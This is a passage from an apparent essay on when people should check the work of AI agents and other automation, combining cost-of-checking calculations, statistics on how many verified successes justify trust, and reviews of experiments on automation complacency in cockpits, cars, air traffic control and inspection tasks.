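In an invented example, an AI agent updates the figures in a weekly sales report. A check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through takes 300 minutes to fix. If *p* is the share of reports the agent gets wrong, each check saves *p* × 0.8 × 300 minutes on average, which equals the 2 minutes spent checking when *p* is about 0.83%, or one report in 120. Skipping the check is a mistake if the agent gets 5% of reports wrong, because a check then saves 12 minutes on average. At an error rate of 0.5%, a check saves only 1.2 minutes, so skipping it is reasonable.

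A user who skips checks when the error rate is 0.5% will eventually let an error through, and her employer may then call her complacent. By this calculation she was not complacent, and neither was the operator who missed 30% of the warnings. If the error rate is 5%, skipping the check is a mistake every week, including the 19 weeks out of 20 when the report is fine.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out a fuller version in which the worker also chooses how long to check, and each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. In its main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, but takes up 600 minutes if it escapes. Checking then saves time overall only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time falls by about 11.5 minutes for every tenfold drop in the error rate, so in this model a careful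 worker checks a better AI less. The share of tasks in which an error escapes stays the same, because the worker takes the whole benefit of a better AI as saved time.

The model also gives the time lost by misjudging the AI's accuracy. With the same numbers, a worker who believes that a fairly error-prone AI is ten times more accurate than it is appears to save about 12 minutes on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is loses only about 7 minutes, through needless checking. A worker who is unsure therefore loses less by checking too much than by checking too little, at least while the true error rate is above the threshold.

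Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When he understated the drafts' error rate tenfold to a reviewer, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The reviewers' instructions gave explicit costs, which people at work seldom have. People also use automated advice less efficiently than they would if they followed such models. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* reports experiments in which people looked for knives in X-ray images of luggage with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results came closest to those of the least efficient strategy considered, a model of deferring to the aid.

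Users of an agent that works in many steps also have to decide how often to check it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked, and varied how likely the user was to check each step. In all three tasks, total time was longest when users either checked rarely and had to redo a lot of work after an error, or checked every step and spent their time on confirmations. But when each step had a 70% chance or less of being correct, the best schedule put a check after nearly every one.

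All these calculations depend on whose losses count. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate and how hard to check, and an institution that has its own stake in the result. Even a rational worker with no bias towards the machine may delegate too much and check too little from the institution's point of view. In the sales report example, suppose the user does only 30 of the 300 minutes of repair and colleagues do the rest. Her own threshold for checking rises to 8.3%, so at an error rate of 5% she gains by skipping a check the firm would want her to make.

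Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour can change abruptly. In their model, a small change in how well a worker checks may switch her from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it, with or without checks. A sudden jump in delegation therefore need not mean a sudden change in attitude. They find that a better AI system can lower the value of a worker's output to the institution, because it leads her to delegate without enough checks.

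### How many successes are enough

The user of the sales agent can apply the rule only if she has some idea of *p*, and a short run of good results is weak evidence of it. If she has verified *k* reports and found no failures, she can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*). After 20 clean reports, that limit is about 14%, far above her threshold of 0.83%. An agent that gets 5% of reports wrong has a 36% chance of producing 20 good ones in a row. She would need about 360 verified successes, nearly seven years of weekly reports, to bring the limit below the threshold.

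Even that assumes her checks catch every error. Her two-minute check misses a fifth of them, so she would need about 450 clean checks to support the same conclusion. The reports would also have to be of the same kind and come from an agent that had not changed in the meantime.

Requiring 95% confidence is stricter than necessary, though, because whether to skip a check depends on the failure rate she should expect on average, not on the highest rate she cannot rule out. If she starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, her expected rate after *n* verified successes is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below the threshold after about 120 successes. Good evidence from other users or from tests on similar reports could lower that number further. Twenty successes alone are not enough under any of these assumptions.

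### Why unchecked work teaches nothing

Suppose the user verifies 20 reports, finds no errors and stops checking. The agent then produces another 200. If its failure rate is 5%, about ten of these contain errors, and if the failures are silent, she doesn't find out about them. She still has only 20 verified successes, so the upper limit on the failure rate is still 14%, but she may well feel that she has 220, which would put the limit at about 1.4%.

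The 200 unchecked reports add no evidence because they look the same to her whether they are right or wrong. An observation is evidence only if it is more likely under one possibility than the other. Bagheri and Jamieson's participants were in the same position when they missed a failure. The gauge reset itself after ten seconds and nobody told them about the failure, so it looked the same to them as normal operation.

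Even visible dangers are hard to learn about in this way. Urs Gruber, of the Swiss avalanche research institute, gives the example of a slope with a one in 20 chance of an avalanche each time somebody skis it. That is far more than safety rules allow, but 19 times out of 20 nothing happens, and people who watch others ski it safely may begin to doubt the rules. Aerossurance describes a similar inference by railway track workers near Doncaster in 2015. They had walked back from a job without having the line closed to trains, and nothing had happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch. The second walk ended in a near miss. Skiers and track workers would at least notice an avalanche or a train, whereas someone who uses a wrong sales figure may never find out that it was wrong.

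Delegation can reinforce itself. A user who has seen no errors checks less, so she is less likely to notice any that occur. If she treats not noticing errors as a sign of success, she grows more confident without any new evidence and has a reason to delegate more. The errors may surface later in somebody else's work, but by then nobody may trace them back to the agent.

A user can fall into this loop by treating a lack of bad news as evidence that the agent is doing well, even if the user isn't lazy or tired. It would also trap someone who began with a correct estimate if the agent later got worse. The opposite error can last just as long, because a person who never delegates doesn't find out that the machine has become good enough. A user who checked a random tenth of the reports would keep getting evidence, but slowly, since collecting 360 verified results would take 3,600 reports.

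### Reading delegation as a warning sign

An employer who sees that a worker has handed the sales report to an agent knows none of the four quantities in the calculation. The same handover is sensible at a failure rate of 0.5% and careless at 5%. If records show that the worker no longer opens the report, the employer knows that she has stopped collecting evidence about the agent, but still can't tell whether the handover is sensible.

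How her checking responds to changes in the risk is more informative. If the report starts going to investors and the loss from an error rises from 300 minutes to 3,000, the threshold drops from 0.83% to 0.083%. A new version of the agent should also make her less sure of its failure rate. In both cases, a user who weighs whether checking is worthwhile should start checking again, at least for a while, whereas one who has stopped paying attention to the task will probably carry on as before. The history of the handover matters too, because a long run of work gives her a basis for delegating more only if she checked it.

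The employer also needs a standard for continuous monitoring that people can meet. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* argues that perfect vigilance is impossible, which would make every human monitor complacent by a standard of unbroken attention. If a driver's attention fades after half an hour of watching a car steer itself, her lapse is dangerous, but a reprimand will not restore her alertness. By contrast, the sales worker who bears a tenth of the cost of her errors may be looking after her own interests, and her employer would do better to make the check quicker or give her a larger stake in the result.

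## Laboratory experiments on noticing automation failures

Psychologists have measured how well people supervise machines by planting failures in simulated radar rooms and cockpits, in cars, and in circuit board inspection, then counting how many people noticed. Most, but not all, of these experiments found that people miss more failures when a reliable machine does part of the work.

### Three jobs at once

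*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of the problem. Forty people took part in its two experiments, which used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, people spent four half-hour sessions flying by hand, managing fuel and watching gauges, much the same three tasks that Bagheri and Jamieson later used. They had to act on a gauge only when an automated routine missed a malfunction.

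For some people, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 88% or a little over half. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People whose automation kept changing noticed 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation stayed the same noticed 33%. This gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the flying and fuel-management tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. Trouble reading the gauges is therefore unlikely to explain why people missed failures in the main experiment. They missed them while they had other tasks to do, as the reallocation theory predicts.

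Surprisingly, the 33% figure includes people whose automation missed almost half of the malfunctions. If complacency came only from a machine's good record, these people should have watched the gauges closely. Perhaps users remember to look when a machine's behaviour changes, and a consistently bad machine gives them no such reminder. But in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, the people with the most reliable automation did worst, so the effect of consistency is less certain than the effect of reliability.

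The figures of 82% and 33% are also for two kinds of automation, with no comparison to unaided monitoring. May and colleagues made that comparison in another experiment in 1993. People noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they noticed fewer than people who monitored without automation. This is more direct evidence that delegation reduces monitoring.

### A conflict detector that made little difference

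In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected to find complacency but did not. They worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to give air traffic controllers computers that would spot conflicts. Forty students watched a mock radar screen for two hours while 16 aircraft moved along two flight paths. The students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, and when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. Half had an aid that announced the matching altitudes. The aid missed two of the 24 matches, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

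The aided students caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that the aid missed (two for each student), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. The aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the first one, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided students. For the last one, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down.

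Thackray and Touchstone's students had no aircraft to fly, so this result agrees with what Parasuraman and colleagues later found when monitoring was the only task. The instructions may also have helped. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid would miss a few conflicts and that their job was to back it up. Both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness afterwards.

The null result is weaker than it looks. Each conflict lasted 90 seconds, whereas a faulty gauge in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment reset itself after ten. Anyone who took 28 seconds to notice a gauge would have missed it, so the longer deadline may have hidden a harmful effect of the aid. The groups were also small. On the last conflict, 15 of the 20 aided students and 16 of the 20 unaided ones responded in time, which is compatible with a true detection rate up to 30 percentage points lower for aided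 students. Thackray and Touchstone themselves urged caution and thought that firm answers might require long field studies with planted errors.

The students kept scanning the screen throughout the two hours. They never missed the three Xs, which they could see at a glance, and found them about as quickly at the end as at the start. But noticing matching altitudes meant comparing numbers in different places, and unaided students took an average of 30.4 seconds to do this in the second hour, up from 19.8 in the first. The students seem to have become worse at working out what they saw.

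### When the machine fails only once

Failures were far more common in the cockpit experiments than in most real systems. Even the most reliable automation in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment missed 12 malfunctions an hour. A driver or pilot may go months without seeing a comparable failure, so some researchers have run experiments in which the automation fails only once.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that fewer people noticed an automation failure when it came late in a half-hour session than when it came early. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) tested people over a longer period. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. In the second of two studies, they had three sessions in which to detect a single automation failure. Realistic levels of automation reliability severely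 impaired their monitoring. They did worse on displays that required more thought, and they got worse as they gained experience with the system, which suggests that inexperience was not the cause of their poor monitoring.

In the dissertation behind the paper, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) also reports that people who expressed more trust in automation, or said they used it more often, monitored less well overall. But trust also rose with the reliability of the system, which the experimenter controlled. People with more reliable automation may have trusted it more and watched it less without the trust itself causing the difference in monitoring.

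De Waard and colleagues (1999) tested drivers in a simulator in which an automated highway system controlled the car. When the system failed, half of the drivers did not take back control. That result alone does not show whether they failed to notice the danger or noticed it and expected the system to recover.

An experiment with a single failure is more realistic than one with 12 an hour, but it yields only one yes-or-no result per person, which is whether they noticed the failure. It also makes it harder to tell who was complacent, since even an ideal monitor with other work to do will miss some rare failures.

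### Looking without noticing

Researchers have recorded where people looked to try to find out what they were doing before they missed a failure. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, poor detection was associated with infrequent looking, but in other studies some people looked in the right place and still failed to respond.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, studied social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a task done in a team than on one done alone. They asked 42 students to inspect pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others saw boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects it had found marked in red. There were 320 pictures in four blocks. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks but missed five of the 24 in the last.

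Each picture was blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of the board she had uncovered. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board on average and spent about the same time searching. But the students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups rated their effort and sense of responsibility similarly high.

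Cymek and colleagues suggest that the robot's partners kept up the routine of searching but put less thought into it. Another possible explanation is that they had less practice at spotting unmarked defects, since every defect had been pointed out to them, while the students working alone had spent about an hour finding defects for themselves. The statistical evidence is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test of the same difference would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cymek and colleagues called for a larger study.

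In an earlier study of human pairs, Cymek and Manzey had people double-check the quality of chemical products. When the first checker made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often. An employer could have detected that decline by counting checks, but would not have found a problem that way with the students who worked with the robot.

Cymek and colleagues describe an experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed its error but missed the error, and could not say afterwards what the information was. They also cite a study of airline pilots, most of whom looked at the display showing the automation's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

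Looking is only the first part of monitoring. The supervisor also has to take in what she sees, compare it with what should be happening, and recognise when a difference requires her to act. An eye-tracker records only where her eyes point, so researchers have to infer the other steps from what she does next.

### Waiting for the car to act

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found that some drivers looked straight at a danger but did not realise they had to act. On a test track, drivers spent half an hour supervising a car that steered itself and followed the vehicle in front. That vehicle then swerved out of the lane to reveal either a stationary inflatable car or a rubbish bag. The automation did not respond to the object for 76 of the drivers, and 21 of them (28%) hit it while looking at it.

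Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed videos of these 76 drivers. Drivers could first glimpse the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the vehicle in front then hid it until about three seconds before. Drivers who crashed generally looked surprised, gripped the wheel, steered and braked later than those who didn't, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Drivers whom the experimenters required to keep their hands on the wheel responded no sooner than the rest.

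Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Before the drive, however, the experimenters had explained the car's limitations and given objects in the lane as an example of when the driver must intervene. Sixty of the 76 participants had received this information in classroom training.

These drivers seem to have misunderstood what the car would do, which is different from failing to watch the road, but the two problems may be connected. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the same drivers' glances over the preceding half-hour, which found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. A driver who believes the car will handle everything has less reason to watch, and may also look up too late to understand what is happening. The same analysis also linked crashing to staring at the centre of the road, so more time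 with eyes forward does not always mean better supervision.

The experiment has some weaknesses. All 76 drivers used the automation, so the crash rate cannot be compared with that of people driving by hand who saw the object equally late. Two members of staff sat in the back seat, and the drivers were all Volvo employees, who may have doubted that their employer would let them hit anything. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the ratings may partly reflect how they explained their behaviour to themselves.

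In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) told 48 drivers that the automation in their simulator could not detect or respond to any hazard. Each person drove through city streets both by hand and with the car controlling its own steering and speed, while eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. When a hazard required them to act, drivers first looked at it about equally early in both conditions, but they braked or steered later with the automation on.

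| Hazard | First action when driving by hand | First action with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 seconds before the hazard developed | 0.39 seconds after |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before |

The delays range from about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and a car at 30 miles an hour covers 13 metres in a second. Trust in the automation does not easily explain the delays, since the drivers knew that it would not brake for anyone. Lee and colleagues discuss the possibility that steering by hand directly links what drivers see to how they move, and that automation breaks this link. If so, a driver who cooperates with the automation has an advantage that a driver who delegates to it cannot regain just by watching the road.

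The instructions may also have contributed, because Lee and colleagues asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible. Braking early for a pedestrian who might never step into the road went against that request. When driving by hand, people were more likely to brake or steer for pedestrians who stopped at the kerb. Waiting for a clearer sign of danger can therefore be a reasonable response to the instructions, even though it leaves less time to stop.

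Lee and colleagues cite a simulator study by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures when they kept their hands on the wheel, which was not the case for drivers on the Volvo track. They also describe a 40-minute simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, in which drivers pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Overall, drivers detected hazards about as well with automation as without it, but their performance declined more steeply over the drive when the automation was on.

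### Attention beyond the eyes

People can look steadily at something without attending to it, so some researchers have measured attention in other ways. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) recorded the electrical brain activity of 20 people in a driving simulator. The drivers pressed a button whenever they heard a high tone in a series of low ones. About a third of a second after a high tone, the brain produces a response called the P3. Researchers treat a larger P3 as a sign that the person is giving the tone more attention.

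The P3 was smaller when the car controlled its own steering and speed than when people drove by hand, although each drive lasted only five or six minutes. This fits better with Young and Stanton's theory that attentional capacity shrinks when there is less work than with the idea that automation simply frees attention for other tasks, since drivers would then have had more attention for the tones. However, the drivers may have spent the freed attention on watching the automation or on their own thoughts. The experiment did not test whether people with a smaller P3 would miss a dangerous failure.

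Automation can also influence what people look at. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes a simulated air traffic control task in which people had one aid that highlighted aircraft that might conflict and another that took over more of the work. They were worse at noticing a failure of the second aid when the highlighting had failed too, which suggests that they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. A supervisor can therefore study the screen diligently and still miss a failure because the highlighting has drawn her attention to the wrong place.

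### Automation that nobody chose

In the comparisons between different kinds of automation, the experimenters, not the participants, decided what the machine would do. This is a strength for studying how automation affects monitoring, because inattentive people could not choose to be in the automated groups.

Most participants were also new to the task and had only a few hours to learn it. That probably makes the problem look smaller than it is in some jobs, given that Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored less well as they gained experience. Frequent failures may have the same effect, because each one a person notices reminds her to keep watching. People in a laboratory also tend to assume they are being observed, which Cymek and colleagues think may hide social loafing. On the other hand, a missed gauge in a simulated cockpit hurts nobody, so a real pilot has much stronger reasons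 to watch. Her colleagues may also tell her about a failure she missed.

The participants' lack of choice is a bigger obstacle to judging whether delegation is a sign of over-reliance. Participants in the 1993 experiment did not decide that the automated routine was good enough to monitor the gauges, and they could not take the job back for ten minutes to check its performance. The gauges also had little to do with the rest of their work. Unlike Anna, who had a plan that depended on the machine's work when she delegated the turn, they had no such plan, so their position was more like Ben's.

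People who choose to delegate might do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. They may have tested the machine first and know which failures to look for, or they may have handed over the work because they were tired of it. Bailey's finding that frequent users of automation monitored less well points towards the second possibility, but it is only a correlation based on self-reported use. Victor Riley's experiments let people choose whether to use an aid, but the findings described earlier concern how often they used it, not how closely they watched it.

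Researchers could test whether heavy delegation is a sign that someone is poor at noticing automation failures. They could first have all participants supervise the same automation for the same length of time and count the failures each person notices, then let them choose how much of the work to hand over. If those who handed over the most had noticed the fewest failures, an employer would have some reason to look more closely at heavy delegators. If they had noticed as many failures as the others, or more, the amount of delegation would be a poor guide to who needs help with supervision.

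## Experiments that compare shared control with delegated control

Most of the experiments described so far compared people who had automation with people who did not, or reliable machines with unreliable ones. They do not show whether a person who keeps part of a job supervises better than one who hands it over. Some researchers have studied this more directly by varying how much control the person has over the machine's work or how much of the work she still does.

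### Controllers with and without a say

SPECTRA was a French research programme in which air traffic controllers worked in a simulator alongside a program that could resolve simple conflicts between aircraft. In the first version, researchers compared two ways of dividing the conflicts. With explicit allocation, the controller chose which conflicts to give to the program. With implicit allocation, the computer gave conflicts to the program when it estimated that the controller had too much to do.

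Controllers performed better with implicit allocation, in which they did not choose what to hand over, but they liked it less. The improvement makes sense, because choosing adds work just when a controller is busiest. But the researchers ordered the conditions poorly, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

In the second version, a planning controller, who looks ahead for problems, worked with a radar controller, who gives pilots their instructions. In the fully explicit mode, people decided who should handle each conflict. In the assisted mode, the computer proposed an allocation, which the planning controller could overrule. The researchers saw signs of complacency in radar controllers who had no say in the allocation.

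This fits Hoc and Debernard's idea that once work is divided, people watch only their own share. A radar controller who did not choose to hand over a conflict may never have looked at it closely enough to know what could go wrong. However, the two controllers also had different jobs. The radar controller was busy talking to pilots and might have neglected the program's conflicts even if he had chosen to hand them over.

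### Handing over the steering

The 2006 test-track study comes closer to comparing cooperation with delegation, because the car steered in one experiment and the driver steered in the other. Drivers who had handed over the steering struggled to take it back when they had to go around an obstacle, although *Human-machine co-operation in car driving for safe lateral control in bends* reports that the device was easy to overpower. The device's way of taking bends also conflicted with theirs.

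In the other experiment, the researchers briefly blocked the driver's view so that the car would drift far enough to trigger the warning or the steering prompt. The warning helped drivers recover. The results for the steering prompt were inconclusive, partly because drivers responded to it so differently. Both worked better when the car was drifting towards another lane than when it was about to leave the road. When the car was about to leave the road, the driver's own sense of danger contributed far more to the recovery than the device did.

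*Human-machine cooperation in car driving for lateral safety* reports no adverse effects of cooperation in this second experiment. That seems to favour keeping the driver at the wheel, but the delegating drivers had to cope when the machine reached its limits, while the cooperating drivers had a machine that worked properly and had to cope when they couldn't see. Drivers who steer for themselves could also come to depend on the warning and pay less attention to their position in the lane. To test this, the researchers would have had to switch the warning off without telling them.

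The difficulty at the obstacle is also ambiguous. A driver may be slow to take over because she wasn't watching, or because she was watching but expected the device to steer round the obstacle, as the drivers on the Volvo track did. Hoc and colleagues wrote only of a "suspicion" of complacency, which seems to be as much as the evidence supports.

### Why delegation looks good in one programme and bad in the other

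Hoc and his colleagues seem to take opposite views of delegation in these two lines of work. Hoc and Debernard proposed function delegation as a remedy for complacency in air traffic control, but in the test-track work, function delegation led the researchers to suspect complacency.

The results differ partly because the studies compared function delegation with different alternatives. Delegating one turn leaves a controller with more of the work than handing over a whole conflict, while delegating the steering leaves a driver with less of the work than steering. Function delegation lies between these extremes, so it can be better than one and worse than the other.

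The two forms of delegation also place different demands on the person. A controller makes a new decision for each turn and needs to know its result before dealing with the next aircraft, whereas a driver presses a button once and the device steers through later bends without further decisions from her. If something goes wrong, the controller may have minutes to correct it, but the driver may have only seconds. The risk may therefore depend on how long a person can go without making a decision about the machine's work and how quickly she must act when it fails. Neither programme varied these two factors separately, so this is a guess.

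The evidence for delegation is also weaker than it appears. In both versions of SPECTRA, people or the computer allocated whole conflicts. The experiments gave Hoc and Debernard a reason to look for an alternative to task allocation, but did not test whether function delegation would solve the problem.

### What people learn by controlling

In 1982 Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens reported an experiment that tested Bainbridge's argument about the knowledge of an operator who is in control. People either tracked a moving target by hand or watched an autopilot do it. Occasionally the system began to respond differently to the controls, and they had to report the change. Those controlling the system detected these changes better than those watching.

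People controlling a system can feel changes through the stick, which might explain the whole difference between them and people who only watch. Kessel and Wickens therefore also had people switch roles. People who had learned the task by controlling it were better at watching the autopilot than people who had only ever watched. Learning by watching brought no similar benefit to people who then took control. The controllers had evidently learned how the system behaved and could still use that knowledge when they switched to watching.

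Prior manual experience matters when judging delegation, because two people who now do the same amount of work may differ greatly as supervisors. Someone who did a job by hand for years before handing it over knows what normal behaviour looks like, while a newcomer who delegates from the first day may check the system just as often but understand less of what she sees.

It is uncertain how long the advantage lasts. De Winter and colleagues reproduce results from a 1958 experiment in which people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and came back one or two years later. Their skill had declined, but they recovered it in about 15 minutes. That could be fast enough for a plant operator who can practise before taking over, but not for a driver who has three seconds. The experiment measured skill at controlling the aeroplane, and the ability to spot a fault may fade at a different rate.

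### Keeping the final decision

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested a design in which the machine does most of a task and leaves the person only the last step. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a flight path, respond when warning lights and gauges became abnormal, and attack targets on the ground. They always did the first two tasks by hand, but handled the targets with no automation, partial automation or full automation. Partial automation found and identified each target but left the pilot to release the weapon. Full automation released the weapon too.

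The pilots followed the path best with fully automated targeting and worst with manual targeting. But they responded to the lights and gauges faster with partial automation than with full automation, averaging 3.28 seconds compared with 3.81. Handing over the last step seems to have helped them follow the path but slowed their responses. Hancock points out that it is hard to say how many milliseconds of delay a given improvement in flying justifies.

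The pilots kept supervising the job they had handed over. Hancock had the automation choose the wrong weapon for the final target, and asked the pilots after the fully automated trial how many targets it had destroyed correctly. All but one accounted for the error in their answers. But they knew the question was coming, and Hancock included it to keep them watching. Each automated trial also lasted only six minutes. People can evidently hand over a whole task and still supervise it when they have a clear reason to check and little time to get bored.

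Pilots may have responded more slowly to the gauges because they were watching the targeting. A pilot who leaves the weapon release to the machine has to look to know that it has happened, unlike one who releases the weapon personally. But neither form of automation produced response times significantly different from fully manual work, and the pilots reported no difference in workload. The half-second gap is therefore weak support for a general rule that people should keep the final decision.

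### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

Engineers usually discuss this choice for cars as one between shared and traded control. In shared control, the driver and the automation perform the same task at the same time. In traded control, which is another term for delegation, the driver hands over a task, supervises the automation and sometimes takes the task back. Shared control is narrower than cooperation in Hoc's sense because it excludes devices that only give warnings.

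The Delft debate concerned haptic shared control, where a motor applies light forces to the steering wheel or pedal. The driver can feel which way the automation is steering and can follow or resist it without switching it off. Mars, Deroo and Hoc (2014), in *Analysis of Human-Machine Cooperation When Driving*, studied the same kind of guidance and varied how much the automation intervened.

Abbink argued that drivers should share control, keeping their hands on the wheel and feeling what the automation is doing, as long as the law holds them responsible and they may have to intervene at any moment. He compared this to riding a horse, and De Winter replied that horse riding may be the most dangerous of all recreational activities. Abbink's best evidence was a simulator experiment that Flemisch and colleagues published in 2008, in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers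 who were sharing control stayed in the lane, while all of those who had handed over the steering left the road.

De Winter first replied that such a failure is very unlikely, because a complete loss of sensors would have to coincide with a bend and an inattentive driver, and because manufacturers investigate failures and correct them. This is a fair point about how much the result matters, but the drivers who had delegated still did much worse when a silent failure came at a bad moment.

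He also argued that sharing control brings little benefit the rest of the time. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 cm from the lane centre when steering alone and 7.4 cm with haptic guidance. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h compared with 106, which may have offset some of the safety gain. Automation can keep a car in the centre of a lane more accurately than a person can, so accuracy seems a poor reason to keep the person involved. Abbink could answer that his main purpose was to have drivers ready when the automation failed, not to improve accuracy.

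In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, a car had to swerve to avoid a pedestrian. De Winter used their results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 such emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%.

| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong guidance through the wheel | 55 |
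| Driver with weak guidance through the wheel | 228 |

The drivers caused collisions even when the guidance was correct, because their steering still affected the car's path. De Winter calculated that the automation would cause fewer collisions than shared control even if it steered into traffic in a quarter of emergencies.

These figures show how much performance suffers when a person stays involved in a job the machine does better, but they don't measure how well a person supervises the machine after handing the job over. The experimenters disconnected the steering wheel when the automation was in charge, so the driver could not have corrected it however carefully she watched. Abbink wanted to exclude emergency systems from the debate for a similar reason. Automatic emergency braking acts at the last possible moment, and drivers don't hold down the accelerator and rely on it to stop the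 car. De Winter accused him of redefining the question to remove a counterexample. For judging complacency, Abbink's exclusion seems right, because a driver with emergency braking has not handed over the driving.

Petermeijer, who was asked to reconcile the opposing positions, thought each side had picked the results that suited it. He noted that there was little evidence for Abbink's claim that physical contact keeps drivers mentally engaged, and that a driver might hold the wheel while thinking about something else. He and others had compared shared and traded control on a test track, using the same steering program for both. The program guided the car uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers using traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those using shared control had to push against the wheel. Both arrangements could be annoying, but the drivers preferred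 shared control.

His proposed answer depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple stretch of motorway, the automation can recognise its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, so trading works well. In a town, where the limits are unclear and events move fast, he favoured shared control, or at least keeping the driver's hands near the wheel. In the most complex traffic, drivers would have to switch off even the shared control. He illustrated this with hypothetical curves, and few experiments have directly compared shared control with trading.

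The machine can issue an early takeover request only if it detects that it has a problem, so a silent failure produces no request. Delegation on a motorway is therefore safe only if silent failures are rare enough or the driver watches closely enough to catch them, though a quiet motorway is where drivers are most likely to become bored.

### The more the machine does

Other researchers have compared systems by their degree of automation, a broader measure of how much of a task the machine does. In a hospital, for example, a machine might highlight abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the drug through an automatic pump. The degree of automation is higher if the machine performs later steps or does more of the work at any one step.

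Wickens and others have argued that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps while the machine works but does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues say this pattern is supported by their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

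For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of 1 means the outcome always rose as automation increased, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means it showed no consistent direction. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the system and what is likely to happen next.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
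|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the person has to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in normal operation is the clearest result. The harm after a breakdown is less consistent. Five of the nine experiments found it, three found essentially no effect, and one found the opposite. The method also records only the direction of each significant difference, so a delay of half a second would count as much as one of ten seconds.

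The harm seemed much greater when the machine went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Six experiments compared these two kinds of automation, but only two measured performance after a breakdown. In those two, the average correlation between this change and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but with so few experiments the figure is much less reliable than its size suggests. If it held up, it would be important support for the distinction between cooperation and delegation, because a person who still chooses the action has to think about the situation.

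These experiments also measured how well people performed once they had to take back control, which depends on skill and preparation as well as monitoring. Someone could notice a breakdown immediately and still perform badly. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that delegation makes recovery harder more strongly than the claim that it makes people stop watching.

### Crews in a nuclear control room

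Most of the people in those 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test for the same pattern among licensed nuclear power plant operators. Crews followed realistic procedures in a full plant simulator with different degrees of automation. With more automation, the crews were no worse at dealing with failures, their workload did not fall, and their situation awareness improved.

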